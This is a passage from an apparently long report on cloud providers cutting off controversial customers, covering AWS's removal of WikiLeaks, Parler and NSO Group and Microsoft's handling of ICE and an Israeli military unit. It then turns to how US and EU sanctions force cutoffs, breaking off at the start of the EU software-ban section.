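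US Senator Joe Lieberman called that week for the government to shut WikiLeaks down. His office also asked Amazon to cut ties with the site, according to CRN's *Amazon*. On December 1 Amazon told Lieberman's staff that it had stopped hosting WikiLeaks, and PBS NewsHour's *WikiLeaks Booted by Amazon, But Site Lives On* (2010) quotes his statement about the decision. AWS does not seem to have warned WikiLeaks beforehand.

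AWS then published an explanation, which Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010) reproduces. AWS denied that a government inquiry or the attacks had prompted it to drop WikiLeaks. It said WikiLeaks had broken the terms of service because it had no rights in the documents and was endangering innocent people by publishing them. *WikiLeaks accuses 'cowardly' Amazon of lying* (2010) quotes WikiLeaks's reply on Twitter: "It is one thing to be cowardly. Another to lie about it."

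AWS's denial could be literally true even if a call from the senator's office led it to drop WikiLeaks, because a call from a senator's staff is not a formal inquiry. AWS said that it did not screen new customers, so the call could have made it look closely at WikiLeaks for the first time and find a real breach. But if WikiLeaks was breaking the terms, it had been doing so since its first day on AWS, while newspapers around the world were writing about the cables, so the timing fits the call better than a routine review.

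The cutoff did WikiLeaks little harm. It quickly moved to another server, its third in a short time according to exchange4media's *International* (2010), and said it would spend its money employing people in Europe. It mainly needed a machine that could serve documents, which many hosts could provide.

### Parler

Parler was a social network, popular with American conservatives, that preferred to remove as few posts as possible. It had rented its servers from AWS since 2018. AWS said that in the weeks before January 2021 it received reports of posts encouraging violence and repeatedly raised them with Parler, but Parler's chief executive, John Matze, said AWS had seemed keen to expand the relationship.

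On January 6, 2021, supporters of President Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol. Employees of Parler's suppliers, including Amazon, pressed their companies to drop the social network, and Google and Apple removed Parler from their app stores over the next three days. Parler admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence, which it blamed on a rush of new users. On January 9 AWS emailed Parler that it would suspend the account at 11:59 p.m. the next day, saying that Parler could not comply with its terms and posed "a very real risk to public safety". Fortune (2021) quotes two Amazon executives who told a court that Parler users were threatening the company's delivery drivers, buildings and managers.

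Parler sued on the morning of January 11, a few hours after its site went dark, and asked a federal court to order AWS to restore service. It made three claims:

- **Contract.** Parler argued that AWS owed it 30 days to fix any breach before ending the agreement.
- **Antitrust.** Parler alleged that AWS had conspired to help Twitter, a larger competitor.
- **Interference.** Parler said AWS had wrongfully damaged its business relationships.

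Ten days later Judge Barbara Rothstein denied the request. Her *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2021) shows how hard it is to win an emergency order against a provider. Anyone seeking such an order before trial normally has to show that they will probably win, that they will probably suffer harm that money cannot repair, that fairness favors them, and that the order would serve the public interest.

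Parler's contract claim failed because the clause right after the 30-day one let AWS terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend, and AWS could suspend any customer in breach. Parler did not deny that some of its users' posts broke AWS's policy. AWS insisted that it had only suspended Parler, but the judge found that this made no difference because the agreement allowed both suspension and termination. AWS now usually has to wait 30 days after a suspension before it terminates, so a customer in Parler's position would have a better argument against termination, but the suspension would still take it offline.

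Parler's antitrust claim required evidence of an agreement between AWS and Twitter, and Parler had none. An AWS executive swore that the two companies had never discussed Parler. Parler also pointed out that AWS had not suspended Twitter over similar posts, but AWS could not have done so because Twitter's main service did not run on AWS. The interference claim required AWS to have acted with an improper purpose or by improper means, and under Washington law a company that exercises its legal rights in good faith does neither. Parler did not bring a free-speech claim, because the First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies.

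Parler said it faced "extinction", which can count as harm that money cannot repair. But it had also conceded that damages could make up for much of the harm, and the judge counted this against granting a court order. The concession may have been a bad mistake, because AWS's current agreement excludes liability for lost revenue. If Parler's did too, it had little chance of collecting those damages. The judge also thought an order would force AWS to keep hosting violent posts before Parler had a working system for removing them.

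She ruled before either side had to hand over documents, and she did not dismiss the claims. Her decision therefore settled only whether Parler should be online while the case went on.

Meanwhile, Parler could not find a new host. Rosenblatt (2021) reported in *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back* that, according to Parler, six other providers had turned it away. From January 17 it had a single static page, which a Russian-owned company protected from attacks. Parler was down for five weeks until full service returned on February 15 on SkySilk, a small Los Angeles host. Its old posts were gone. Parler also promised to screen for violent content with software and human reviewers, which is roughly what AWS had asked for.

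On March 2 Parler dropped the federal suit and filed a new one in a Washington state court. According to MyNorthwest's *Parler drops Amazon lawsuit, then files new one in King County court* (2021), the new suit asked for damages instead of restored hosting. Amazon moved it to federal court and accused Parler of seeking a friendlier judge. The Chronicle reported that Judge Rothstein returned the case to state court that September. It was still ongoing in February 2022, when Parler (2022) announced that it had subpoenaed Twitter for documents. Neither side seems to have announced how the case ended, and there is no known ruling on whether AWS broke the contract.

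Parler's owner sold the network in 2023 and filed for bankruptcy in April 2024 with more than $10 million in debt (Archer, 2024, *Ex-Parler Owner Files For Ch. 11 With Over $10M Debt*). The cutoff probably contributed to the bankruptcy, but it came three years earlier, and Parler had other troubles, including its removal from Apple's store until May 2021 and a long fight with Matze, whom its board fired less than three weeks after the site went down.

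### NSO Group

NSO Group is an Israeli company that sells Pegasus, spyware that can copy a phone's messages and photos and secretly turn on its microphone. In July 2021, a group of 17 media organizations reported that some of the governments using Pegasus had aimed it at journalists and activists. On July 18, Amnesty International, which worked on the investigation, published a technical study of infected phones. One phone had sent information to a service behind Amazon CloudFront, a network that passes web traffic between users and servers.

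Amnesty suspected that NSO had moved to such services after researchers at Citizen Lab, a Canadian group, exposed its earlier servers. A large cloud company's network hides a customer's machines from some of the internet scans researchers use. The Wire reported that Amnesty traced up to 73 Pegasus servers to Amazon's network.

A day after the study came out, AWS said it had shut down the infrastructure and accounts linked to NSO. In *Amazon shuts down infrastructure linked to NSO Group following Pegasus project findings* (Cox, 2021), a spokesperson said AWS had acted quickly "when we learned of this activity". NSO apparently got no notice, and a warning would have given it time to move its servers. NSO denied the accusations and said its tools existed to save lives by preventing crime and terrorism.

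AWS's cutoff inconvenienced NSO but did not stop it. Amnesty had also found Pegasus servers at two other American hosts, DigitalOcean and Linode, and Data Center Dynamics reported that other companies were still hosting Pegasus after the cutoff. NSO had already rebuilt its infrastructure once, after Citizen Lab exposed it.

### When Microsoft did not act

Pressure does not always lead a provider to drop a customer. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after reporters described the unit's surveillance of Palestinian phone calls. In February 2026 Microsoft refused a similar demand over US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants.

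No Azure for Apartheid, a group of Microsoft workers, called on the company to end its relationship with ICE after leaked files showed the agency's growing use of Azure. Other Microsoft workers had made the same demand in 2018. According to +972 Magazine's *ICE tripled its reliance on Microsoft in last six months*, ICE's data on Azure grew from about 400 terabytes to almost 1,400 between July 2025 and January 2026. The files also showed that ICE used Microsoft's tools for searching and analyzing images and video.

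Microsoft answered that its terms forbid the mass surveillance of civilians and that it did not believe ICE was doing this. It also asked Congress, the administration and the courts to draw "clear legal lines" on how police may use new technology. PC Gamer's *Microsoft's ties with ICE come under fire* reported that, according to the workers, Microsoft also told them it had "no visibility" over the kind of data ICE was storing. If the workers quoted the company correctly, Microsoft had not based its belief on the data itself. In May 2025 it had similarly said that its view of Israel's government cloud was limited, four months before it found evidence to support parts of the reporting on Israel.

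Two differences might explain why Microsoft acted against the Israeli unit but not against ICE. Reporters had described what the Israeli unit stored and how it used the material, while the ICE files showed only how much data there was, which could have been records of detention centers or deportation flights. ICE is also an agency of Microsoft's own government, at a time when technology companies were trying to improve relations with President Trump. Only the first explanation would reflect well on Microsoft, but two cases are too few to tell which one is right.

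Other firms faced the same demand that month. Semafor's *Corporate leaders face employee pushback over ICE ties* (2026) reported that more than 1,400 Salesforce employees backed a letter against working with ICE. More than 1,000 Google workers demanded an end to their company's ICE contracts, according to No Tech for Apartheid's *1000+ Google Workers Demand End To Company's ICE Contracts*. KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reported that protesters had also camped at Microsoft's headquarters in August 2025 over its work for the Israeli military, and that a year later they were still asking it to end that work entirely.

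### Publicity or monitoring?

| | WikiLeaks, 2010 | Parler, 2021 | NSO Group, 2021 | ICE, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | AWS | AWS | AWS | Microsoft |
| Customer's conduct | Published leaked US cables | Left up posts encouraging violence | Ran spyware servers | Stored large amounts of data; contents unknown |
| Who pressed | A US senator's office | Suppliers' employees, after the Capitol riot | Amnesty and 17 media organizations, by publishing findings | Microsoft workers |
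| Provider's reason | Terms of service: no rights in the documents, risk to people | Terms of service: no effective moderation, risk to public safety | Activity described by Amnesty | No breach that it believed in |
| Notice | Apparently none | Less than two days | Apparently none | No cutoff |
| What came next | New host almost at once | Five weeks offline, two lawsuits | Servers remained at other hosts | Service continued |

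Critics often say that providers act on publicity more than on their own monitoring. The NSO case supports this most clearly. The servers were on AWS's own network, but AWS said that it acted when it learned of the activity, which Amnesty had just made public. In the WikiLeaks case, AWS had little need for monitoring because the nature of the site was already widely known.

Parler fits this pattern less well. If AWS's account is right, it had already known about the posts for weeks and had been complaining to Parler privately. The riot and the decisions by Google and Apple seem to have made AWS less willing to tolerate the posts. Publicity was not enough in the ICE case, where Microsoft could say that nobody had shown a breach of its terms. Hetzner blocked the Solana validators without any known public campaign, so providers can also act on their own rules.

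These cases are a poor sample for judging whether publicity drives most cutoffs, because people only hear about publicized ones. If a provider closed 1,000 accounts in a year after its own staff found abuse, and three more after a public outcry, newspapers would report the three, and readers would wrongly conclude that publicity drives nearly every cutoff. Google's automated searches for malware suggest that unpublicized cutoffs are far more common. The known cases do support a narrower claim, that when a customer is famous or controversial, a provider tends to wait until outside pressure forces a decision.

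Refusals to take on a customer are even harder to count than cutoffs. The refusals by six providers that turned Parler away in January 2021 are publicly known only because Parler talked about them.

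## What happened when Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit?

Five months before it refused to drop ICE, Microsoft disabled some of an Israeli military unit's Azure services over the surveillance of civilians. Press reports identify the customer as Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for the Israeli army, much like the National Security Agency in the United States, but Microsoft has referred only to a unit of the Israeli Ministry of Defense. Microsoft hired outside lawyers, announced the cutoff to its staff and later published a summary of the inquiry, so the public knows more about this decision than about AWS's removal of NSO Group. Outsiders still do not know which services Microsoft disabled or whether the surveillance continued elsewhere.

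### From "no evidence" to a cutoff

In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had risen sharply after Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023. The military used Azure to transcribe and translate calls and messages gathered through mass surveillance, then checked the results against its own AI systems for choosing airstrike targets, according to an AP summary of the findings in SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*.

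Microsoft (2025) responded in May that it had reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to find more facts. It said the reviewers, who interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. The workers' group No Azure for Apartheid, which later campaigned over ICE, asked for the full report. One of its organizers, Hossam Nasr, called the statement a "PR stunt", according to Fortune.

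On August 6 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published a much more specific account, drawing on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources at the company and in Israeli intelligence. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Unit 8200 had previously kept the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers. Its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to keep the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank, more than those servers could hold. He met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, and Microsoft engineers then helped the unit build a separate, customized area within Azure.

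By July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, and smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources also said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

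On August 15 Microsoft announced a second review, led by the American law firm Covington & Burling. Later that month protesters occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (The National, *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review*, 2026). On September 25 Smith told employees that Microsoft had disabled some services for the unit. The company took 50 days to act on the reporting, while AWS took about a day in the NSO case.

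### What Microsoft could see

Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the inquiry followed two principles: Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, and it does not look at customers' content in this type of investigation. The second principle makes the first hard to enforce, because recorded phone calls are customer content.

The lawyers therefore worked from Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Such records can show how much storage a customer rents, in which country, and which AI services it uses. They cannot directly show whether a file is an intercepted call or a training video, although an email between engineers might mention it. Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments barred it from accessing.

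Microsoft has disclosed little of what it found. The evidence included the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith said it supported "elements" of The Guardian's reporting but did not say which elements it did not support. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the final account from June 2026, says the factual findings did not change after Covington finished its work.

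The storage figures came from leaked Microsoft documents, so their match with Microsoft's records mostly shows that the leak was genuine. The claims about what the unit stored and how it used the recordings rest mainly on the reporters' intelligence sources. Several sources described the same project, which makes these claims fairly credible, but Microsoft has not confirmed them.

Microsoft disputed other parts in August 2025, before the second review:

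| Point | Microsoft's account | Reporters' account |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the work with Unit 8200 | Cybersecurity, including tests of Azure's protections | Storing intercepted calls on a huge scale |
| Nadella's part | Attended the 2021 meeting for 10 minutes | Backed the project and called the partnership "critical" |
| What the company knew | Was not aware that anyone used its services to collect civilians' calls | Executives at the Israeli subsidiary heard that the files were audio and that the unit had run out of space |

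The Israeli army went further than Microsoft after the August report, denying that Microsoft was helping it, or had ever helped it, to store or process data. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's finding that the ministry used the company's storage in the Netherlands. The army may have meant that Microsoft only rented out the machines, but it did not say so in its statement.

*Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, argues that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because the employees who knew the most were the least forthcoming with reviewers. One of the reporters' sources said that some of the project's engineers had served in Unit 8200. If employees in Israel withheld what they knew, interviewing dozens of people would not have helped the reviewers much.

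### What Microsoft disabled and what it kept supplying

Microsoft disabled "specified" subscriptions belonging to the ministry, including its use of certain cloud storage and AI services. The ministry's other subscriptions could keep running. Microsoft would not tell AP how it would stop the military from moving the work to one of the military's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions.

Most of the relationship continued. In its final summary, Microsoft said it still supplied the ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services, "including language translation", among other things. It also continued to help protect Israel from cyberattacks. AP had reported that the military used Azure to translate intercepted conversations. An army has many harmless uses for translation, but Microsoft would struggle to tell them from the use that caused the scandal without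 looking at content.

Software licensing continued too. Shehadi (2026) reported in *Revealed*, for Middle East Eye, that Microsoft signed a contract worth more than $100 million with the Israeli government in 2024. Madhyamam's *Microsoft signed $125m contract with Israel during first year of Gaza genocide*, a Malayalam-language account of that report, puts the contract's value at 464 million shekels, or about $125 million, and its end date in 2027. The budget documents behind the report don't identify the software or the military units that use it.

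Microsoft has not said which clause it relied on. In May 2025 it described its terms as forbidding harm to people and effects that the law prohibits. In August it said they forbade mass surveillance of civilians, and in its final summary it mentioned both the acceptable-use policy and a code of conduct for AI services. The clause matters because the ministry could have contested a suspension under the acceptable-use policy by arguing that it had complied, if Microsoft's standard terms applied. Microsoft calls the relationship a "standard commercial" one, but the contract is not public.

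Microsoft did not say outright in either Smith's notice or the final summary that the ministry had broken the terms. Fabian's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* cites a Guardian report that Microsoft did say so to Israeli officials in private. Microsoft also invited the ministry to show that its use of the disabled services was consistent with the terms, but has not published any reply. An innocent explanation would have been awkward to prove, since the ministry would have had to show a foreign company an intelligence unit's files.

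### Did the surveillance stop?

The recordings may have left Microsoft's servers well before the cutoff. The Guardian reported in September that Unit 8200 had quickly moved its data out of the Netherlands after the August story. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* repeats the Guardian's figure of up to 8,000 terabytes and says the Guardian's sources believed the data might be going to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli army commented, so the destination remains an allegation. In its final summary, Microsoft says only that the ministry "apparently planned" to move the data to a competitor, citing public reports.

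In December 2025 the campaign group Eko asked Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which regulates Microsoft's European business, to investigate. The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025) reports an allegation, supported by screenshots from a Microsoft system, that the unit's transfer away from Microsoft began the day after The Guardian's story. If so, the unit started leaving seven weeks before Microsoft disabled any services.

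The complaint also cites employees who allege that Microsoft helped remove evidence of the surveillance from European data centers, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025). Microsoft disputes this, saying that customers control their own data and that a customer had moved data in August, according to a summary by the news aggregator Particle News, *Irish regulator assessing complaints over Microsoft’s role in Israeli surveillance*. Screenshots of a large transfer would fit either version, so the dispute depends on what Microsoft's staff did and knew. The regulator told reporters that the complaint was "under assessment", according to Al-Monitor's *Microsoft faces complaint EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025).

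Microsoft's caution probably helped the unit. The company announced its review six weeks before it acted, which gave its investigators time to check the facts but also gave the unit time to copy its files. Military officials told Israeli reporters that the unit had backed everything up and lost nothing. Even after the cutoff on September 25, the unit may have been able to retrieve any remaining files, since Azure normally leaves the storage of a disabled subscription readable. Microsoft has not said whether it left the unit's storage readable.

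Even with a copy of the recordings, the unit would have had to rebuild its software on new machines and retrain its staff, which Ynet's *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* estimated could take months. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) expected a short-term drop in the efficiency of the analysis used to prepare strikes, but not paralysis. An Israeli security official told AP there would be "no damage", but an official would be likely to say that even if there were.

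The unit therefore probably lost time and money, but there is no public evidence that the cutoff ended the surveillance. One intelligence source had told the reporters that buying servers would have been much cheaper than using Microsoft's, so the unit might eventually manage without a cloud provider. If the recordings did go to AWS, another cutoff may be less likely, because Amazon reportedly gave up the right to suspend Israel's service under Project Nimbus. That promise may not apply, however, since Ynet describes the army's own cloud as separate from Nimbus.

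Smith promised only that Microsoft's services would not be used for mass surveillance. The company could keep that promise whether the unit deleted the recordings or moved them elsewhere.

### Too small a step, or a breach of trust?

Rights groups welcomed the decision but asked for more. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) describes a joint letter urging Microsoft to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities and end any relationship that contributed to abuses. Amnesty International (2025) made a similar demand and wanted other cloud providers to act too. Nasr, whom Microsoft had fired in October 2024 after an unauthorized vigil, called the cutoff an "unprecedented win" but complained that it covered "a small subset of services to only one unit".

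Many Israelis saw the decision as ungrateful. Ynet's analysis noted that Microsoft's cybersecurity business relies heavily on Israeli start-ups founded by veterans of Unit 8200. Israel Hayom saw the decision as support for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's argument that Israel should become self-sufficient in security industries. The business newspaper Globes, in *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026), called the decision unilateral and said Microsoft's image in Israel was at a low.

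Ari Hoffnung, who runs an American network of Jewish investors, made the most detailed case against Microsoft in Ynet's *Microsoft pulls the plug on Israel—and shoots itself in the foot*. He accepted that Microsoft may enforce its terms but objected that it had apparently never suspended a government under its own policies before, although it does business in countries with bad human rights records. He also thought customers would trust the cloud less if activists could get a service switched off. This worry seems overstated for most customers, whose contracts already allow much faster suspensions, but is a real concern for governments that keep secret data on foreign servers.

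Hoffnung's charge of a double standard is impossible to judge unless Microsoft discloses more. He asked the company to say how it monitors governments and where else it has disabled services on human rights grounds. Critics on the other side also want more disclosure. Amnesty, Access Now and other groups wrote to Microsoft in May 2026 asking it to publish the findings of its investigation, according to EFF, a digital-rights group that signed the letter.

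Smith's answer to both was that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and decides, like any company, what products and services to offer. This is a good reply to someone who says Microsoft must serve Israel or must act as a court for war crimes, but it is less useful for an existing customer. Under its standard 2019 agreement, Microsoft needs a cause to end a paid subscription, so its freedom to choose what it sells would not have been enough to end one.

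Yotam Berger (2025), a Stanford legal scholar who once worked for Israel's deputy state attorney, argues in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* that a company can be a rare outside check on security agencies by refusing to host their surveillance. Courts, he writes, tend to defer to these agencies, especially in wartime. But he doubts that companies are well placed to decide which programs are abusive. He asks whether Microsoft's objection to surveillance would extend to Excel or Windows, which the same officers presumably use. If providers often act alone, he expects governments to stop relying on foreign ones, which would remove the check.

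### The shake-up at Microsoft Israel

In May 2026 Microsoft announced that Alon Haimovich, the head of its Israeli sales business, was leaving after four years. It gave no reason. Globes reported that he left after a visit to Israel by investigators from headquarters, who suspected his team of not being fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several managers in the governance department also left.

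Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* gave a similar account, but its company sources denied Globes' report that Microsoft France would temporarily run the business. Both outlets said that Microsoft feared other units were breaking its terms, and that data held in Europe exposed it to lawsuits and fines there. So the investigation had a commercial motive as well as an ethical one.

Microsoft's final summary, published on June 4, does not mention the departures, as The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) points out. EFF complained that the public should not have to infer the connection. In August Microsoft hired Nati Amsterdam, who had run Nvidia's Israeli business, as the new manager. By then the military was relying less on Microsoft. Globes had reported in May that defense units had moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon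 and Google, and that the ministry planned to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026.

### Would Microsoft notice sooner next time?

The final summary announced five changes:

- **Contract reviews.** Microsoft is strengthening the checks it makes before signing deals related to national security.
- **Security clearances.** It will review how it oversees employees' clearances in some countries outside the United States.
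- **Policy reviews.** It will periodically check how its acceptable-use and national security policies apply as projects or political circumstances change.
- **Staff guidance.** It will train employees on what customers may not do and when to refer a question to someone more senior.
- **Reporting.** Employees can raise concerns, anonymously if they wish, through a channel called Trusted Technology Review.

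The reporting channel would probably have caught Unit 8200's project earliest. According to the leaked documents, Microsoft engineers were in daily contact with the unit, and the reporters' sources suggest that some staff could guess what the audio files were. A worried engineer could have alerted headquarters in 2022, three years before The Guardian published its story. But the channel works only if employees are willing to use it. Microsoft had fired workers who protested over Israel, and some staff may not trust its policies against retaliation for reports.

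Changing how Microsoft handles security clearances could help with employees who wanted to tell headquarters what they knew but could not. An engineer with an Israeli clearance might break Israeli law by describing a secret project to managers in Washington State. Microsoft has not said that clearances kept any employee silent, and it promises to obey clearance laws everywhere, so under a better policy headquarters could at most learn that some employees know things they cannot report.

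The contract reviews would have helped in 2021 if the unit had described its plans honestly. Microsoft says the unit presented the work as a test of cloud security, and a reviewer who relied on that description might have approved it. A reviewer who asked why a cybersecurity project needed room for a million calls an hour would have been more likely to notice the problem.

Of the five, only the policy reviews are aimed at existing customers whose use changes, as the Israeli military's did after October 2023. In these reviews, Microsoft is reconsidering what should trigger extra checks. A sudden rise in an intelligence agency's storage would be a sensible trigger, since Microsoft can see it on the bill without opening any files, but the summary does not mention it. Microsoft's sales staff had a reason not to ask about such growth, because the company expected Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds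 of millions of dollars over five years.

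## How do sanctions force a cutoff, and what happened in Russia?

Microsoft decided for itself whether to cut off the Israeli unit, which services to disable and when. Sanctions leave a provider much less choice. They are legal bans on dealing with a particular country, company or person, and a provider that keeps serving a sanctioned customer breaks the law.

American sanctions matter most in cloud computing because AWS, Microsoft and Google must obey them wherever their customers are. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs the sanctions, says they bind every company incorporated in the United States, its foreign branches, and American citizens wherever they live. Foreign companies must also not cause an American company to break sanctions, which a Turkish reseller risks doing if it passes American software on to Iran.

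### From a listing to a cutoff

OFAC's best-known tool is designation, which means adding a person or organization to its List of Specially Designated Nationals. The list is mostly for people and companies that the government links to things like terrorism, drug trafficking or hostile states, although the United States has also designated officials of the International Criminal Court. Once a target is designated, or "blocked," Americans may not do business with it. They must freeze any of its property they hold and report the freeze to OFAC within 10 business days. The target still owns the property but cannot use, move or sell it.

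For a cloud provider, this means stopping the service and refusing payment. The rules for the customer's files are less clear, but OFAC's advice about parcels may apply by analogy. A shipping company must keep a parcel if it finds that a blocked person has an interest in it, but may send back one that merely had a forbidden destination. OFAC's definition of property includes intangible assets, so a blocked customer's database might be treated like the first parcel, and the provider could neither return nor delete it without permission. However, many sanctions programs exempt "information or informational materials", and a customer could argue that its files qualify. A provider's lawyers would probably ask OFAC and leave the files untouched until it answered.

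Some sanctions cover a whole territory. In October 2026, OFAC's list of these territories consisted of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Crimea and the Russian-occupied regions of Donetsk and Luhansk, but not Russia itself. The United States bans certain kinds of trade with Russia and blocks many Russian companies and people, but it does not prohibit all dealings with a firm merely because it is Russian.

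OFAC can also permit dealings through licenses. A general license is published, and anyone who meets its conditions may use it without applying. OFAC's list of current general licenses in 2026 included one for telecommunications and some internet communications involving Russia. A specific license covers only the applicant, and OFAC decides each request separately. Some general licenses give people time to end their dealings, and without one there is no grace period. When the Moscow Exchange came under sanctions in June 2024, OFAC allowed two months for winding down.

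### Owners who do not appear on the list

A provider must check who owns its customers as well as whether their names are on the list. Under the 50 percent rule, a company counts as blocked if blocked persons together own half or more of it, even if OFAC has never named it. In one of OFAC's examples, a company is blocked because two blocked persons each own 25 percent of it.

The rule also applies through chains of companies. Suppose a listed businessman owns half of a holding company, which owns half of a software firm. His share makes the holding company count as blocked, and the holding company's share makes the software firm count as blocked too, although his indirect stake in it is only 25 percent. If he owned 49 percent of the holding company, neither company would be blocked, even if he ran both.

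The details a customer gives to open a cloud account do not show who owns the company. This gap has been costly for Microsoft. OFAC (2023) described 1,339 apparent violations between 2012 and 2019, in which Microsoft sold or activated software, or provided related services, for blocked customers and people in sanctioned places. The sales were worth about $12.1 million, and most of the apparent violations involved blocked Russian companies or people in Crimea.

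Much of the trouble came from resellers, which did not always tell Microsoft who the final customer was. Microsoft's screening also missed companies half-owned by persons on the sanctions list, and names written in Cyrillic or Chinese characters. Microsoft was sometimes slow to recheck existing customers when the list changed. Some of its staff in Russia seem to have evaded the checks on purpose. After Microsoft turned down a subsidiary of Stroygazmontazh, a blocked company in the oil and gas industry, employees in Russia placed the subsidiary's orders under a false name.

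Microsoft reported the violations itself and paid OFAC $2.98 million, plus a smaller sum to the Commerce Department. It closed the blocked customers' accounts and disabled their license keys, and it now screens customers continuously instead of only when they buy something. It also changed its "suspension and shutdown" procedures to disable access when it discovers a sanctioned customer. A company can lose Microsoft's services years after signing up if a sanctioned person buys half of its shares.

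### Why providers refuse more than the law requires

The penalties for violating sanctions encourage over-compliance, which means refusing dealings that sanctions do not forbid in order to avoid legal risk. OFAC can fine a company that did not know about a violation and had no reason to know, as Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* explains, and Morrison Foerster's *U.S. Sanctions Enforcement* adds that being unfamiliar with the rules is no defense. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is the greater of $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, according to the regulations as reproduced by CustomsMobile. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* confirms that the government left penalty levels unchanged this year. Criminal punishment, which can include 20 years in prison, requires a willful violation.

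In a hypothetical case, a customer pays a provider $1,000 a month, of which $300 is profit, and the provider's staff think there is a 5 percent chance that listed people own half of the company. If OFAC counted each of a year's 12 monthly bills as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $4,532,400. A 5 percent chance of paying that is an expected loss of about $227,000, compared with $3,600 in annual profit from the customer.

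OFAC rarely seeks penalties near the maximum. Microsoft could have faced $404.6 million and paid less than 1 percent of it. If the provider expects to pay 1 percent of the maximum, its expected penalty falls to about $2,270, and keeping the customer seems to leave it roughly $1,330 a year better off. Paying a lawyer for one day to trace the customer's shareholders would use that up. A customer that pays $1 million a month would easily justify a week of a lawyer's time, so over-compliance probably falls hardest on small customers from countries that compliance departments consider risky.

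A provider risks little by wrongly cutting off a customer, because its standard contract excludes liability for the customer's lost revenue. The customer also can't get official proof that it isn't sanctioned, because OFAC does not certify that someone is not on its lists.

In its compliance framework, OFAC promises to look favorably on a company that had an effective compliance program when it broke the rules. That should reduce over-compliance a little, since a careful provider has less to fear from an honest mistake, but companies get no credit under the framework for keeping a lawful customer.

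The 50 percent line used to be the simplest part of the rules, but it became less simple in March 2026, when OFAC published guidance on sham transactions, in which a blocked person appears to give up property but keeps an interest in it. The warning signs include transfers to relatives and transfers made close to the date of designation. Davis Polk, an American law firm, objects that OFAC now seems ready to treat a company as blocked because a listed person can direct it or benefit from it, whatever the share register shows. In some earlier cases about trusts, OFAC had penalized people who relied on legal advice based on OFAC's own public guidance. Suppose a businessman sells a 60 percent stake in a company to his sister a week before his designation. A cloud provider that sees only the sister's name now has to ask whether he still controls the company, and it may find it easier to close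 the company's account.

### Russia, 2022 and 2023

The American companies began leaving Russia before any law specifically banned supplying business software to the country. Microsoft suspended new sales soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and in March AWS stopped accepting new customers from Russia and Belarus. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company was acting "in compliance with governmental sanctions decisions", but the sanctions at that point probably didn't require it to halt all new sales. AWS cited its own long-standing policy against doing business with the Russian government.

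Existing customers mostly kept their service, and many did not hurry to replace it. The Record's *Russians will no longer be able to access Microsoft cloud services* reported in 2024 that up to 90 percent of Russia's corporate and state customers had used Microsoft products, but did not name the source of the estimate. But Nikolai Komlev, head of an association of Russian computer manufacturers, said Oracle "left more abruptly, along with prepaid licenses", and that lawsuits followed between distributors, installers and the companies that had paid.

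Russian companies lost some of their remaining services in 2023. According to The Moscow Times' *Microsoft Blocks Russian Corporate Clients From Cloud Services, Vendor Says* (2024), Russian media reported that Google had begun blocking Workspace, its office software, for Russian companies sanctioned by the United States. Russian companies stored about 30 percent of their corporate information in Workspace. In August 2023 Microsoft said it would stop renewing Russian companies' licenses and stop processing payments by transfer to local bank accounts. A company under no sanctions could therefore still lose its software when its license expired.

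### Europe's software ban

The European Union made the withdrawal a legal duty in its twelfth package of sanctions on Russia, adopted on December 18, 2023. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2023/2878* (2023) added the software ban to the EU's main Russia regulation. The law firm DS Avocats notes that the ban became paragraph 2b of Article 5n. Some press reports mistakenly cite a neighboring regulation, 2023/2873.

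The ban covers two groups of software. Cleary Gottlieb's *Further EU Sanctions Against Russia* lists them:

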